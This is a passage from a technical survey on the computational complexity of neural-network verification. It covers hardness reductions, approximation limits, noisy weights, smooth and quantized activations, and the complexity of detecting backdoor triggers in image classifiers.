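|---|---|---|
| 2 inputs, 1 hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs | 2^1000, about 10^301 | 1000^2 = 10^6 |
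| 5 inputs, 6 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs | 2^300, about 10^90 | 50^30, about 10^51 |
| 784 inputs, 2 hidden layers of 50 ReLUs | 2^100, about 10^30 | 50^1568, about 10^2664 |

For networks that classify images, counting regions this way is useless, because the number of inputs is in the exponent.

These numbers are upper bounds on the cases a verifier might have to examine, not running times. The estimate of 10^51 is also higher than necessary, because fifty flat boundaries divide five-dimensional space into at most 2,369,936 regions, not 50^5 = 312,500,000. Using the smaller number for each of the six layers gives about 2 × 10^38 cases. No computer could check that many one by one, but verifiers can often rule out many regions at once, as the safety proofs that Isac and colleagues recorded for these networks showed.

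### Why the number of inputs stays in the exponent

A fixed-parameter algorithm would remove d from the exponent of n. Froese and colleagues showed that such an algorithm almost certainly does not exist, which had been an open problem. They consider the simplest form of the query, whether a network with one output ever produces a positive value, with no restriction on the inputs.

Their proof for one hidden layer is a reduction from *multicolored clique*. Given a graph whose nodes each have one of k colours, this problem is to decide whether one can choose one node of each colour with an edge between every two chosen nodes. The reduction produces a network with exactly k inputs, one per colour, however large the graph is. A reduction from 3-SAT with one input per variable would not help here, because the number of inputs, d, would grow with the formula.

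Suppose there are three colours and two nodes of each. Give every node a whole number:

- red: 1 and 2
- green: 4 and 8
- blue: 13 and 21

Let edges join 1 to 8, 1 to 13, 8 to 13, 2 to 4, and 2 to 21. Setting the red input to 1 means choosing node 1, and the other colours work the same way.

For each node with number w, the network contains a spike made of three ReLUs:

ReLU(8(x − w) + 1) − ReLU(16(x − w)) + ReLU(8(x − w) − 1)

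The spike equals 1 at x = w, falls to 0 at a distance of 1/8 on either side, and stays 0 beyond that. For each edge, the network has a similar spike that is twice as wide and depends on the sum of two inputs. For example, the edge from 1 to 8 has a spike where the red and green inputs add up to 9. The network outputs the sum of all the spikes.

| Input (red, green, blue) | Node spikes | Edge spikes | Output |
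|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 8, 13) | 3 | 3, at the sums 9, 14 and 21 | 6 |
| (2, 4, 21) | 3 | 2, at the sums 6 and 23 | 5 |

No edge joins 4 and 21, so the second input falls short.

The reduction must number the nodes so that each sum identifies one pair. If the red nodes were 1 and 2 and the green nodes 3 and 4, an edge from 1 to 4 would also count as an edge from 2 to 3, since both sums are 5. The reduction therefore uses a *Sidon set*, a set of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, such as 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and 21.

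With k colours there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of colours, so the output is at most k + k(k − 1)/2, or 6 in the example, and a clique reaches this maximum. Conversely, suppose some choice of inputs gives an output above the maximum minus 1. Each colour and each pair of colours contributes at most 1, so every contribution must be positive. Each input is then within 1/8 of some node's number, and the sum of any two inputs is within 1/4 of the sum of those two nodes' numbers. All other sums of node numbers for that pair of colours are at least 1 away, so the edge spike can be positive only if an edge joins the two nodes. The chosen nodes therefore form a clique. Subtracting 5 from the output in the example, or k + k(k − 1)/2 − 1 in general, makes the output positive somewhere exactly when the graph has such a clique.

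### W-hardness and running time

Multicolored clique with parameter k is W[1]-hard. Most researchers believe that not all problems in the classes W[1], W[2] and so on are fixed-parameter tractable, just as they believe that P and NP are different. These classes are defined using a problem about Boolean circuits, which are networks of "and", "or" and "not" gates. The problem is to decide whether setting exactly k of a circuit's inputs to true can make its output true. W[t] contains the problems that reduce to this one for circuits of some fixed depth in which no path passes through more than t gates with three or more inputs. The reduction must keep the new parameter below some function of the old one. A problem is W[t]-hard if every problem in W[t] reduces to it through such a reduction.

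Froese and colleagues prove that, for every fixed ℓ of at least 2, deciding whether an ℓ-layer network ever has a positive output is W[ℓ − 1]-hard in d, even if all biases are zero. Deeper networks can represent formulas with more alternating levels of "and" and "or", so the class rises with depth. For deeper networks, the reduction is from the problem of deciding whether such a formula has a satisfying assignment with exactly k true variables. Each of the network's k inputs is the index of one variable to make true, so the input (3, 7) makes the third and seventh variables true. The first hidden layer uses spikes to turn these indices into truth values, and each later layer evaluates one level of the formula.

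If the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, is true, no algorithm can solve multicolored clique in f(k) · n^(o(k)) steps, where o(k) stands for anything that grows more slowly than k. Since d = k in the reduction for one hidden layer, the exponent in the running time of any algorithm for the network problem must then grow at least in proportion to d. Froese and colleagues show that the exponent must likewise grow at least in proportion to ℓ when the number of inputs is fixed, even at one.

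In this sense, listing the regions is optimal up to a constant factor in the exponent. The theorem does not rule out an algorithm that reduces the exponent for the collision-avoidance networks from 30 to 10, which would lower the bound from 10^51 to 10^17.

### Cases with efficient algorithms

If the depth and the number of inputs are both constant, n^((ℓ − 1)d) is polynomial in n, so the query takes polynomial time. This is practical only when both are very small. With two inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs, there are at most 500,501 regions to check. With five inputs and six hidden layers, the running time is still polynomial, but of degree 30.

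A different question about the same networks can be easier. A layer is *injective* if no two inputs give the same output. For example, the pair ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) is injective, but ReLU(x) alone is not, because every negative input gives 0. Deciding whether one ReLU layer is injective is coNP-complete, but the 2024 paper by Froese and colleagues gives an algorithm whose running time is about (d + 1)^d times a polynomial, where d is the input dimension. The exponential factor does not depend on the number of ReLUs, so for d = 5 it is 6^5 = 7,776 whether the layer has 50 ReLUs or 50,000.

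A layer is injective exactly when, in every region, the active ReLUs provide enough independent equations to determine all d input values. The algorithm searches for a region where they do not:

1. Start without assuming that any ReLU is active.
2. Set aside the ReLUs whose weights add no new independent equation to those already assumed active.
3. If some input in the current part of the space makes all the other ReLUs inactive, the active ones cannot determine the input, so the layer is not injective.
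4. Otherwise, at least one of the other ReLUs is active at every point. By Helly's theorem, a result about intersections of convex sets, at most d + 1 of them are enough to cover the current part of the space. Assume each of these in turn to be active, and repeat from step 2.

Every assumption adds an independent equation, so a branch ends after at most d assumptions. Each assumption is chosen from at most d + 1 options, so there are at most (d + 1)^d branches.

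The same shortcut does not work for the reachability query. Once d independent equations determine the input, the other ReLUs don't matter for injectivity, but whether an output exceeds a threshold depends on what all the active ReLUs add to it. Even for injectivity, the shortcut works only with one layer. Froese and colleagues prove that with a second hidden layer, deciding whether a network is not injective is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs.

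## Is an approximate answer easier, or a network with random noise in its weights?

Neither is easier in the worst case, that is, for an algorithm that has to work on every ReLU network. Some other NP-hard problems do become easy when a rough answer is enough. For example, dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them is NP-hard, but a random division puts half of all the edges between the groups on average. Other problems are hard only on contrived instances, and a little noise makes those instances easy. This happens with the linear programs that are hard for the simplex method.

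### The smallest adversarial perturbation

An approximate answer may be enough for a user who wants to know how robust a classifier is at an input c. Let F be a network whose single output is at most 0 at c and positive wherever the classifier's decision is wrong. The *smallest adversarial perturbation*, r₀, is the distance from c to the nearest inputs with a positive output. If a verifier proves that no input within distance r has a positive output, then r is a lower bound on r₀. The bound is within a factor α if r₀ is at most α · r.

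Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, prove that even a loose guarantee is out of reach. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates r₀ within a factor of

(1 − o(1)) · ln n

where n is the number of neurons and o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to 0 as n grows. Distance here means the ℓ1 norm, which is the sum of the changes to all the coordinates. For scale, ln 10,000 is about 9.2.

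The proof is a reduction from *set cover*, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that every element is in at least one chosen set. For example, with the elements 1, 2 and 3 and the sets A = {1, 2}, B = {2, 3} and C = {1, 3}, no single set covers everything but any two do, so the smallest cover has size 2. Repeatedly choosing the set with the most uncovered elements always gives a cover within a factor of about ln n of the minimum size, where n is the number of elements. In 2014, Irit Dinur and David Steurer completed the proof that no polynomial-time algorithm does noticeably better unless P = NP.

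Weng and colleagues give the network one input for each set, with 1 for "chosen" and 0 for "not chosen". With d sets and δ = 1/d, it computes

```
t_j = ReLU(x_j − 1 + δ) − ReLU(δ − x_j)     for each set j
v_i = the largest t_j among the sets that contain element i
F   = the smallest v_i
```

ReLUs can compute the maxima and minima, as in the max network. At the starting point c, every input is 0 and F = −δ.

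The value t_j is positive only when x_j is above 1 − δ, so F is positive exactly when the sets whose inputs exceed 1 − δ form a cover. Each of those inputs has to move by slightly more than 1 − 1/d, so r₀ is (1 − 1/d) times the size of the smallest cover. In the example, r₀ is 2 · 2/3 = 4/3. The input (0.7, 0.7, 0) corresponds to choosing A and B, lies at distance 1.4, and gives F ≈ 0.03. A good estimate of r₀ would give an equally good estimate of the size of the smallest cover.

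The formula for t_j handles fractional inputs. A simpler network could check, for each element, that the inputs of the sets containing it add up to at least 1. It would accept (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which takes half of each set and is not a cover. In the network above, every t_j is 0 at that input, so F is 0.

The theorem has two weak points. In the proof, n counts the elements to be covered, but the network also needs neurons for the sets and for the maxima and minima. If the total is n³, for example, its logarithm is 3 · ln n. The proof therefore supports a bound of some constant times the logarithm of the number of neurons, but that constant is not obviously 1. The result also depends on the norm. If distance means the largest change to any one coordinate, as in most robustness queries, choosing every set requires no more distance than choosing one, so r₀ is 1 − 1/d whatever the sets are.

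The clique network of Froese and colleagues closes both gaps with one extra neuron. In the example with three colours, the network's output minus 5 is 1 at the clique (1, 8, 13). If the graph had no clique with one node of each colour, this difference would be at most 0 everywhere. Suppose we add ReLU(x1 − 1,000,000) to the difference and let c be the origin. If there is such a clique, the result is positive at an input whose coordinates are all at most 13. If there is none, the result can be positive only where x1 exceeds a million. An estimate of r₀ within a factor of 1,000 would distinguish these cases in either norm. We can replace the million with a number thousands of digits long, so no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a constant factor unless P = NP.

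### The largest output

A user might ask for an estimate of the largest output over the allowed inputs instead of a distance. Froese and colleagues prove that approximating this maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, even with one hidden layer. The clique network again shows why, because its maximum after the subtraction is 1 if the graph has a clique and at most 0 otherwise. An algorithm always within a factor of 100 would have to return at least 0.01 if there is a clique and nothing positive if there isn't, so we could tell from its output whether the graph has a clique.

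Such an algorithm would distinguish a positive maximum from a maximum of zero, which is the reachability query. The result therefore adds little to the hardness of that query, and it has little bearing on additive error. As in the 3-SAT reduction, the gap between the two cases stays at 1 while the range of outputs grows. With 20 colours the range is 210, so an error of 1% of the range is 2.1, which is too large to determine whether there is a clique.

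With a second hidden layer, estimating the maximum output to within an additive error is also hard. If the output of the clique network, after the subtraction, passes through one more ReLU, the new output always lies between 0 and 1. Its maximum is 1 if there is a clique and 0 if there is not, so any estimate of the maximum with an error below 1/2 would show whether there is a clique, even though 1/2 is half the output's range.

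Bournez and colleagues state that approximating the worst-case output with an additive error below 1/4 is NP-hard even for narrow networks, those of width 4 with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1. They derive the 1/4 threshold from the number that flags invalid digits in their Turing machine simulation.

### The Lipschitz constant

The *Lipschitz constant* of a network is the smallest number L such that moving the input by any distance changes the output by at most L times that distance. Knowing this one number would give a certified radius at every input. For example, if the output is the lead of the correct label over its closest rival, and the lead at some input is 3, then no perturbation smaller than 3/L can change the decision.

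A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so L is the slope of its steepest piece. The max network has two pieces, one where the output is x1 and one where it is x2. If distance means the largest change to any coordinate, L is 1. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives a quick upper bound on L, but here that bound is 2 · 3 = 6. Weng and colleagues found that bounds of this kind are usually too loose to be useful.

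Finding L exactly requires knowing which activation patterns occur. If only the first ReLU of the max network is active, the output is x1 − x2, with slope 2. But this pattern requires x2 = 0, so it holds only on a line and does not form a piece. Ruling out such patterns takes a search much like the one for the reachability query.

Aladin Virmaux and Kevin Scaman proved in 2018 that computing L is NP-hard for Euclidean distance and one hidden layer. Froese and colleagues extended this to all ℓp norms, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞ (the largest change in any coordinate). They also showed that, if the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true, the number of inputs stays in the exponent of the running time, as it does for the reachability query.

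With two hidden layers, even approximating L within any constant factor is NP-hard. This follows from the clique network with its additional ReLU, whose output is 0 everywhere if the graph has no clique and rises to 1 somewhere if it has one. L is therefore 0 in the first case and positive in the second. As with the maximum, an approximation within any factor would distinguish these cases and so decide whether the graph has a clique.

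One useful exception is the *input convex* network, in which every weight after the first layer is at least 0, making the function convex. Froese and colleagues show that L can be computed in polynomial time for these networks when distance is the sum of the changes. A convex function's slope never decreases along a straight line, so its greatest slope in any direction is its slope far out in that direction. Running the network without its biases gives that slope. Two runs per input are enough, one for increasing it and one for decreasing it.

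### Noise in the weights

The networks in the hardness proofs have carefully chosen weights, so the problem might no longer be hard if each weight were changed slightly at random. *Smoothed analysis* is a way to test this. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced it to explain why the simplex method is fast in practice. An adversary chooses the worst instance, random noise slightly changes every number in it, and the running time is averaged over the noise. If that average is polynomial for every instance the adversary could choose, slow instances are rare even near the worst one.

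Under a standard assumption, no complete verifier is fast in this sense, according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a July 2026 technical report by Mojtaba Soltanalian. The report names no journal or conference, so it has probably not been peer reviewed. Soltanalian acknowledges substantial use of language models in exploring the proof and drafting the text. However, the main steps are short enough to check by hand.

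Soltanalian adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11 (about 0.0005) to every weight and bias, then rounds each result to a fixed number of binary digits and clips it to the range from −2 to 2. The allowed inputs and the threshold for an unsafe output do not change. The verifier has to give the exact answer for the noisy network, not the original one.

The original network comes from a 3-SAT formula and has four ReLUs for each clause. Let a, b and c be the values of the clause's three literals, so that each is x or 1 − x for some input x between 0 and 1. The clause contributes

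```
  2/3 · ReLU(a − 1/2) + 2/3 · ReLU(b − 1/2) + 2/3 · ReLU(c − 1/2)
− ReLU((a + b + c)/3 − 1/3)
```

to the output. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, each true literal adds 1/3, and the last ReLU takes 1/3 back for every true literal after the first. A true clause is therefore worth 1/3 and a false one 0. With m clauses, of which u are false, the output is (m − u)/3.

Inputs between 0 and 1 cannot do better, and rounding shows this as it did for the one-layer reduction. Let D be the sum of the distances of the clause's three variables from 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, and let M be the mean of a, b and c. The contribution of the clause simplifies to

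min(M, 1/3) − D/3

This is at most 1/3, which is what the clause contributes if rounding makes it true. If rounding makes it false, M was equal to D/3, so the clause contributed at most 0 before rounding. Rounding therefore never lowers the output, so the largest output over all allowed inputs is (m − u)/3, where u is now the smallest number of clauses that an assignment can make false.

Soltanalian uses two small formulas, or blocks, to test this. Both have three variables and eight clauses, which makes 32 ReLUs.

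| Block | Fewest false clauses | Largest output |
|---|---|---|
| All eight clauses that use each variable once | 1 | (8 − 1)/3 = 7/3 |
| The same, but with (X0 or X1 or X2) replaced by a copy of another clause | 0 | (8 − 0)/3 = 8/3 |

The first block is the unsatisfiable example from the discussion of 3-SAT. The second block omits the only clause that is false when all three variables are false, so setting them all to false satisfies the formula. Both networks output −4/3 at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the input on which the first published reduction fails.

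### A margin that grows with the formula

A gap of 1/3 between satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas is too small to withstand noise in a large network. A formula with 1,000 clauses gives a network with up to about 14,000 weights and biases. If noise changes all of them, the effects can add up to far more than 1/3. The proof therefore needs unsatisfiable formulas in which every assignment makes many clauses false.

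A theorem that Johan Håstad proved in 2001 implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. A reduction that preserves this separation is called a *gap reduction*. The network's largest output is m/3 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0.9 · m/3 = 0.3m for the other kind. Soltanalian sets the threshold halfway between these values, at 19m/60, which leaves a margin of m/60 on either side.

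The same gap shows that approximating the maximum within an additive error is hard even with one hidden layer. Estimating the maximum with an error below m/60, which is 5% of m/3, would distinguish the two kinds of formula. The clique network with one hidden layer was not enough to prove this, because its gap did not grow.

The remaining step is to compare the margin with the effect of the noise. Moving a single weight or bias by some amount changes the output by at most twice that amount, on every allowed input. For many of the parameters the factor is smaller than 2, and the factors for all of them add up to at most 23m. The average size of Gaussian noise, ignoring its sign, is about 0.8 standard deviations. The noise therefore moves the output by at most about

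23m · 0.8 / 2048 ≈ 0.009m

on average, while the margin is about 0.017m. For 1,000 clauses, the margin is 16.7 and the average bound on the shift is 9.0. Both grow in proportion to m, so larger formulas do not bring them closer together.

The bound varies with the noise, but it is a sum of many independent terms, so its variation grows only like the square root of the number of clauses, m. For 1,000 clauses, its standard deviation is at most about 0.1, far smaller than the gap between 9.0 and 16.7. Soltanalian shows that the noise changes the network's verdict with probability at most e^(−m/8). The proof uses at least 64 clauses, so this probability is at most about 0.0003.

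Soltanalian's calculations with copies of the eight-clause blocks show why a growing margin matters. They give the noise level at which the bound on the shift stays within the margin half of the time. When every block is unsatisfiable, this level barely changes, from 0.00115 for one block to 0.00113 for 128. When only one block is unsatisfiable, it drops from 0.00115 to 0.0000085 over the same range.

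The networks tolerate much more noise than the proof allows. At a standard deviation of 0.042, about 86 times the level in the theorem, the verdict stayed the same 69.5% of the time for single blocks and 99.1% of the time for networks of 128 blocks. At 0.063, the noise shifted the largest output in one direction on average, and adding blocks no longer brought the rate close to 100%. The theorem does not depend on these figures, which illustrate the mechanism for small, separate blocks.

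### From a noisy network to a verdict on the formula

Suppose that some complete verifier took polynomial time on average over the noise, for every original network. Anyone could then decide which kind of formula they had:

1. Build the network for the formula.
2. Add random noise to its weights and biases.
3. Run the verifier for up to 100 times its average running time.
4. Answer "satisfiable" if the verifier reports "unsafe".

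This can give the wrong answer if the noise changes the verdict, if the verifier runs out of time, or because a computer can only approximate Gaussian noise. The probabilities are at most about 0.0003, 0.01 and 0.01 respectively, so the answer is right well over two thirds of the time. *BPP* is the class of problems that a randomised algorithm can solve in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3 on every instance. Repeating such an algorithm and taking the majority answer makes the error probability as small as one likes.

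The verifier would therefore put an NP-hard problem, and with it all of NP, in BPP. So unless NP is contained in BPP, no complete verifier has a polynomial average running time on noisy versions of every network. Most researchers believe that NP is not contained in BPP, an assumption that implies P ≠ NP because every problem in P is also in BPP. The conclusion holds even for networks with one hidden layer, at most three inputs per ReLU, and original weights between −1 and 1.

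The argument also works with problems other than 3-SAT. Soltanalian notes that a network with two ReLUs for each edge of a graph can compute the sum of |x_i − x_j| over all the edges. Its maximum over inputs between 0 and 1 is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when the nodes are divided in two. A random division puts half of the edges between the groups on average, but Håstad proved that getting arbitrarily close to the maximum is NP-hard. This again gives a gap that grows with the size of the instance.

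### What a fast verifier can still do

All these results concern guarantees that hold for every network, but an algorithm without such a guarantee can still give good bounds on many networks. Weng and colleagues published two such algorithms together with their theorem. On small networks, where Katz and colleagues' verifier could find the exact smallest perturbation, the algorithms computed lower bounds within a factor of two to three of it and were more than 10,000 times faster than the verifier. They also produced bounds for trained image classifiers with more than 10,000 neurons within tens of seconds on one processor core. The bounds are always valid, but they are not guaranteed to be close to r₀ on every network.

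Soltanalian's theorem also starts from a network that an adversary chose, and the noise is small compared with the weights. Trained networks might have wide margins between safe and unsafe outputs, or few unstable neurons, and either could make verification fast.

Noise would not help fast verifiers that may answer "unknown" either, because they would still give that answer often on some networks. Suppose a polynomial-time verifier gave a correct "safe" or "unsafe" verdict on just 1% of the noisy copies of each network. Adding fresh noise a few hundred times to the network that encodes a large formula would then almost certainly produce at least one copy with a verdict. Since the noise hardly ever changes the right answer, that verdict would decide the formula. If NP is not contained in BPP, every fast verifier must therefore answer "unknown" on more than 99% of the noisy copies of some networks.

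## How does the difficulty change with the activation function, the arithmetic or the property?

The reachability query is NP-complete when the network uses ReLU and exact arithmetic and the specification consists of linear inequalities. With a smooth activation function, nobody knows whether the query is decidable. With rounded arithmetic, it stays NP-complete for linear specifications but can become harder for richer ones. Some other properties of ReLU networks are harder to verify than reachability, mostly because they combine "there exists" with "for all".

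### Smooth activation functions

Many networks use activation functions with curved graphs, such as the sigmoid σ(x) = eˣ/(eˣ + 1), which rises from 0 to 1, and tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1, which has the same shape but rises from −1 to 1. Checking activation patterns does not work for these networks, because a curve does not consist of finitely many straight pieces. A verifier can still write the network as a formula over the real numbers, but the formula needs operations beyond addition, such as exponentiation.

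The simplest case is a network whose neurons square their sums. It can multiply two values, since (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab, so a reachability query can express any system of polynomial equations. The *existential theory of the reals* is the problem of deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and *∃ℝ* is the class of problems that reduce to it in polynomial time. This class contains NP and lies within *PSPACE*, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Tarski's theorem on real addition and multiplication shows that all these problems are decidable. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) lists network reachability as ∃ℝ-hard for many common non-linear activation functions.

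The sigmoid also needs the exponential function. A verifier can replace y = σ(x) with

(eˣ + 1) · y = eˣ

which turns the query into a sentence about real addition, multiplication and exponentiation. Tarski asked in the 1950s whether an algorithm can decide all such sentences, and the question is still open. Angus Macintyre and Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that one can if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproven statement in number theory, is true. In that case, verifying sigmoid networks is decidable too.

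Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, proved a converse. If an algorithm could verify every network built from ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and the function NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1), it could also be used to answer Tarski's question. Their proof recovers the logarithm from the activation functions. For x between 0 and 1,

ln x = a − 2b + c, where σ(a) = x, tanh(b) = x and c = NLReLU(x)

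For example, with x = 0.5, a is 0, b is about 0.549 and c is about 0.405, which gives about −0.693, or ln 0.5. For x of at least 1, NLReLU(x − 1) alone equals ln x. Logarithms then provide multiplication, because uv = w means ln u + ln v = ln w for positive numbers. A reachability query contains only "there exists" quantifiers, but another result by Macintyre and Wilkie reduces Tarski's question to sentences of that form.

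The converse depends on NLReLU, which few networks use. For networks with only sigmoids, the problem might be decidable even if the answer to Tarski's question is no. Isac and colleagues report that it is decidable for sigmoid networks with one hidden layer. For smooth networks in general, they knew of no algorithm that always stops with a correct answer.

### Allowing a tolerance

Suppose a network computes σ(x) + σ(−x) for x between −1 and 1, and any output above 1 is unsafe. The output is always exactly 1, so the network is safe. A verifier that computes with increasing precision finds upper bounds closer and closer to 1 but may never prove that the output does not exceed 1. A short algebraic argument settles this example, but no known method settles every such borderline case.

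A tolerance removes these cases. Bournez and colleagues include a number δ > 0 in each instance. The answer must be "unsafe" if some allowed input gives an output within δ of the unsafe region, and "safe" if every output is more than 2δ away from it. Between these distances, either answer is acceptable. With δ = 0.01, the answer for the network above must be "unsafe", although the network is safe. If only outputs above 1.05 were unsafe, the answer would have to be "safe". A "safe" answer is therefore always right, but an "unsafe" answer may be a false alarm for a safe network that has outputs within 2δ of the unsafe region.

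This problem is NP-complete for sigmoid, tanh and most other activation functions in use, even for networks of width 6. A rounded input can serve as the certificate, and about log₂(L/δ) binary digits per coordinate are enough, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. L can grow exponentially with depth, but its logarithm cannot. To check the certificate, a computer calculates the output to within a fraction of δ and compares its distance from the unsafe region with 1.5δ.

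Verification remains NP-hard with smooth activation functions because they can approximate ReLU. For example, ln(1 + e^(kx))/k differs from ReLU(x) by at most 0.7/k. The earlier reductions still work if the approximation is close enough, because they leave a gap between the outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas.

### Finite number formats

A *quantized* network stores each weight and each neuron's value in a fixed number of bits, often 8 or fewer. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić, 2020), each neuron computes a weighted sum plus a bias, multiplies the total by a power of 2, rounds down, and clips the result to a range from 0 to 2^N − 1.

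A network with fixed-point arithmetic has finitely many possible inputs, so its reachability query is decidable. Trying them all is infeasible, since an 8-bit network with 784 input values has about 10^1888 possible inputs. With linear specifications, the query is still in NP, because an input that satisfies it is a short certificate that can be checked by running the network. The query is also still NP-hard, because the one-layer reduction from 3-SAT uses only weights of −1, 0 or 1 and biases that are multiples of 1/2, which a fixed-point format with enough bits for the sums handles without rounding errors.

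Henzinger and colleagues proved a higher lower bound, PSPACE-hardness, for verifying quantized networks against specifications in *bit-vector logic*. This logic treats a number as a string of bits, and its formulas apply "and", "or" and "not" to whole strings, position by position, and compare the results.

The proof is a reduction from the problem of deciding whether a logical sentence with "for all" and "there exists" is true. Take this sentence:

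for every a there is a b such that, for every c, (a = b) or c

It is true, because b can copy a. The reduction gives each variable a string with one position for each combination of values of a and c:

```
a:  0 0 1 1
c:  0 1 0 1
b:  p p q q
```

The strings for a and c are fixed, while the network's input sets the string for b. Because b may depend only on a, its bits must agree wherever a has the same value, so its string has the form ppqq. The specification evaluates "(a = b) or c" at all four positions at once and compares the result with 1111. Choosing p = 0 and q = 1 satisfies it. If the condition were b = c, the sentence would be false, because b would need the string 0101, which does not have the form ppqq.

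With k "for all" variables, the strings have 2^k bits. The instance stays short because it gives this width in binary, which takes only k + 1 digits. An input, however, has exponentially many bits and is too long to be an NP certificate.

The increase comes from combining the network with the specification language. Satisfiability for this bit-vector logic alone is NP-complete, even with widths written in binary, because the logic treats each bit position separately. The network's arithmetic connects the positions through carries and shifts, and the specification can test all of them at once, which linear inequalities cannot do.

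Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, show that quantization itself does not make verification harder, contrary to a common misreading of this result. They prove that verifying an already quantized network is NP-complete, even with bit-vector specifications. The instance includes every bit of the network's weights, so a width of 2^k would make the instance exponentially long in k. The PSPACE lower bound applies when the instance consists of a network with rational weights and a separate number giving the width at which to run it.

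In that setting, Alsmann and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point numbers. Their algorithm uses an automaton that reads the inputs and outputs one bit position at a time, starting with the least significant. It stores only the carries, some rounding information and a guessed activation pattern, which fit in polynomial memory. Floating-point numbers are harder to handle because adding two of them requires shifting one by the difference between their exponents, and the automaton might have to store exponentially many bits. The method still works if the exponent has a constant number of bits. For general floating-point formats, the best known upper bound is NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose yes-answers have certificates that a computer can check in exponential time.

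They also claim that linear specifications stay NP-complete in this setting, but their proof relies on rounding the weights in polynomial time. The weight 1/3, for example, is 0.010101… in binary, and writing it out to 2^k places takes exponential time. The proof therefore establishes the claim only for widths that are polynomial in the length of the instance, which include every format in practical use.

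Henzinger and colleagues suggested that PSPACE-hardness helps explain why tools for quantized networks handle much smaller networks than tools for real-valued ones. That explanation is unlikely to hold for ordinary robustness queries, which have linear specifications and small widths. They also give a more convincing reason, which is that rounding turns the activation function into a staircase with up to 2^N steps, so linear programming loses most of its advantage. Their improved encodings reduced the median running time on a 6-bit network for handwritten digits by a factor of more than 500 among the queries that finished.

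### Quantifiers and the polynomial hierarchy

A specification can combine linear inequalities with "and", "or" and "not" without making the query harder. Isac and colleagues build the combination into the network. For example, −ReLU(−p) − ReLU(−q) is at least 0 exactly when p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0. The complexity can rise when a property alternates between "there exists" and "for all".

The *polynomial hierarchy* classifies problems by these alternations. Its first level consists of NP (Σ₁) and coNP (Π₁). A problem is in Σ₂ if its question has the form "is there a short string u such that, for every short string v, a polynomial-time check accepts u and v?" Π₂ problems start with "for every" instead, and each higher level adds one more alternation. Most researchers believe that every level contains problems that the levels below it do not.

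Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding sentences of linear real arithmetic with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is complete for the level Σ_k of the polynomial hierarchy if the first block is "there exists", and for Π_k if it is "for all". The simplest case of this theorem puts the reachability query in NP. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) applies the theorem to networks. A ReLU network's formula has a variable for each neuron, but the input determines the neurons' values, so these variables can join the input's block without adding an alternation. The quantifiers in the property therefore give an upper limit on its level in the hierarchy.

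Wurm's manuscript is dated 25 September 2026. He used a language model to propose definitions and draft arguments, and says he checked every proof himself.

Two networks are *equivalent* if they give the same output on every input. This property has one "for all" block, so it is in coNP. To prove that it is coNP-complete, Wurm builds a network M from a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. On inputs of 0s and 1s, M returns the number of true clauses, and on any other input it returns at most the number for the nearest assignment. The network

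g = ReLU(M − (m − 1))

is therefore equivalent to a network that always returns 0 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. For the unsatisfiable formula with eight clauses, M never exceeds 7, so g is 0 everywhere.

*Monotonicity* requires that the output never fall when one particular input rises. A lender might need this so that an additional risk factor never lowers an applicant's risk score. The property compares two runs of the network, but both inputs belong to the same "for all" block, so it is also in coNP. To show hardness, we add an input t that ranges from 0 to 1 and make the output ReLU(g − t). This output is always 0 if g is always 0, but it falls as t rises if g is positive for some input, so checking monotonicity in t decides whether g is always 0. Monotonicity is therefore coNP-complete, like the ordinary safety question.

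### Backdoor triggers

Someone who supplies training data can plant a *backdoor* in an image classifier. The classifier behaves normally unless the image contains the trigger, a small patch with particular pixel values, in which case it always picks the attacker's label. Searching for a trigger means asking whether there is a setting of the patch such that every image containing it gets that label. This question combines an existential quantifier over patch settings with a universal quantifier over images.

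Wurm proves that this problem is Σ₂-complete if each pixel in the patch takes a value from a finite list. An example is the formula (u or v) and (u or not v), with two literals per clause for brevity, where the patch is the input u. The first label's score is M, the number of true clauses, and the attacker's label always scores 1.5. If u = 1, both clauses are true when v is 0 or 1, so the first label wins. If u = 0, at most one clause is true whatever v is, so the attacker's label wins and u = 0 is the trigger. In general, a trigger exists exactly when some assignment to the patch variables makes the formula unsatisfiable. Sälzer and Lange asked in 2022 whether such alternations lead to complete problems higher in the hierarchy, and this is an example at the second level.

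The finite list matters because a real-valued patch could contain values that represent neither true nor false. In Wurm's network, the literal u has value 2u − 1 and "not u" has value 1 − 2u, both clipped to the range from 0 to 1. At u = 1/2, both are 0, so the count of true clauses is 0 and the network outputs the attacker's label, even though the formula (u or not u) is true for every assignment. With 256 grey levels, the reduction can prevent this by adding a steep ramp between two neighbouring levels, so that every level becomes exactly 0 or 1. No continuous function can do this for all real numbers. Whether the real-valued problem is also Σ₂-hard is open.

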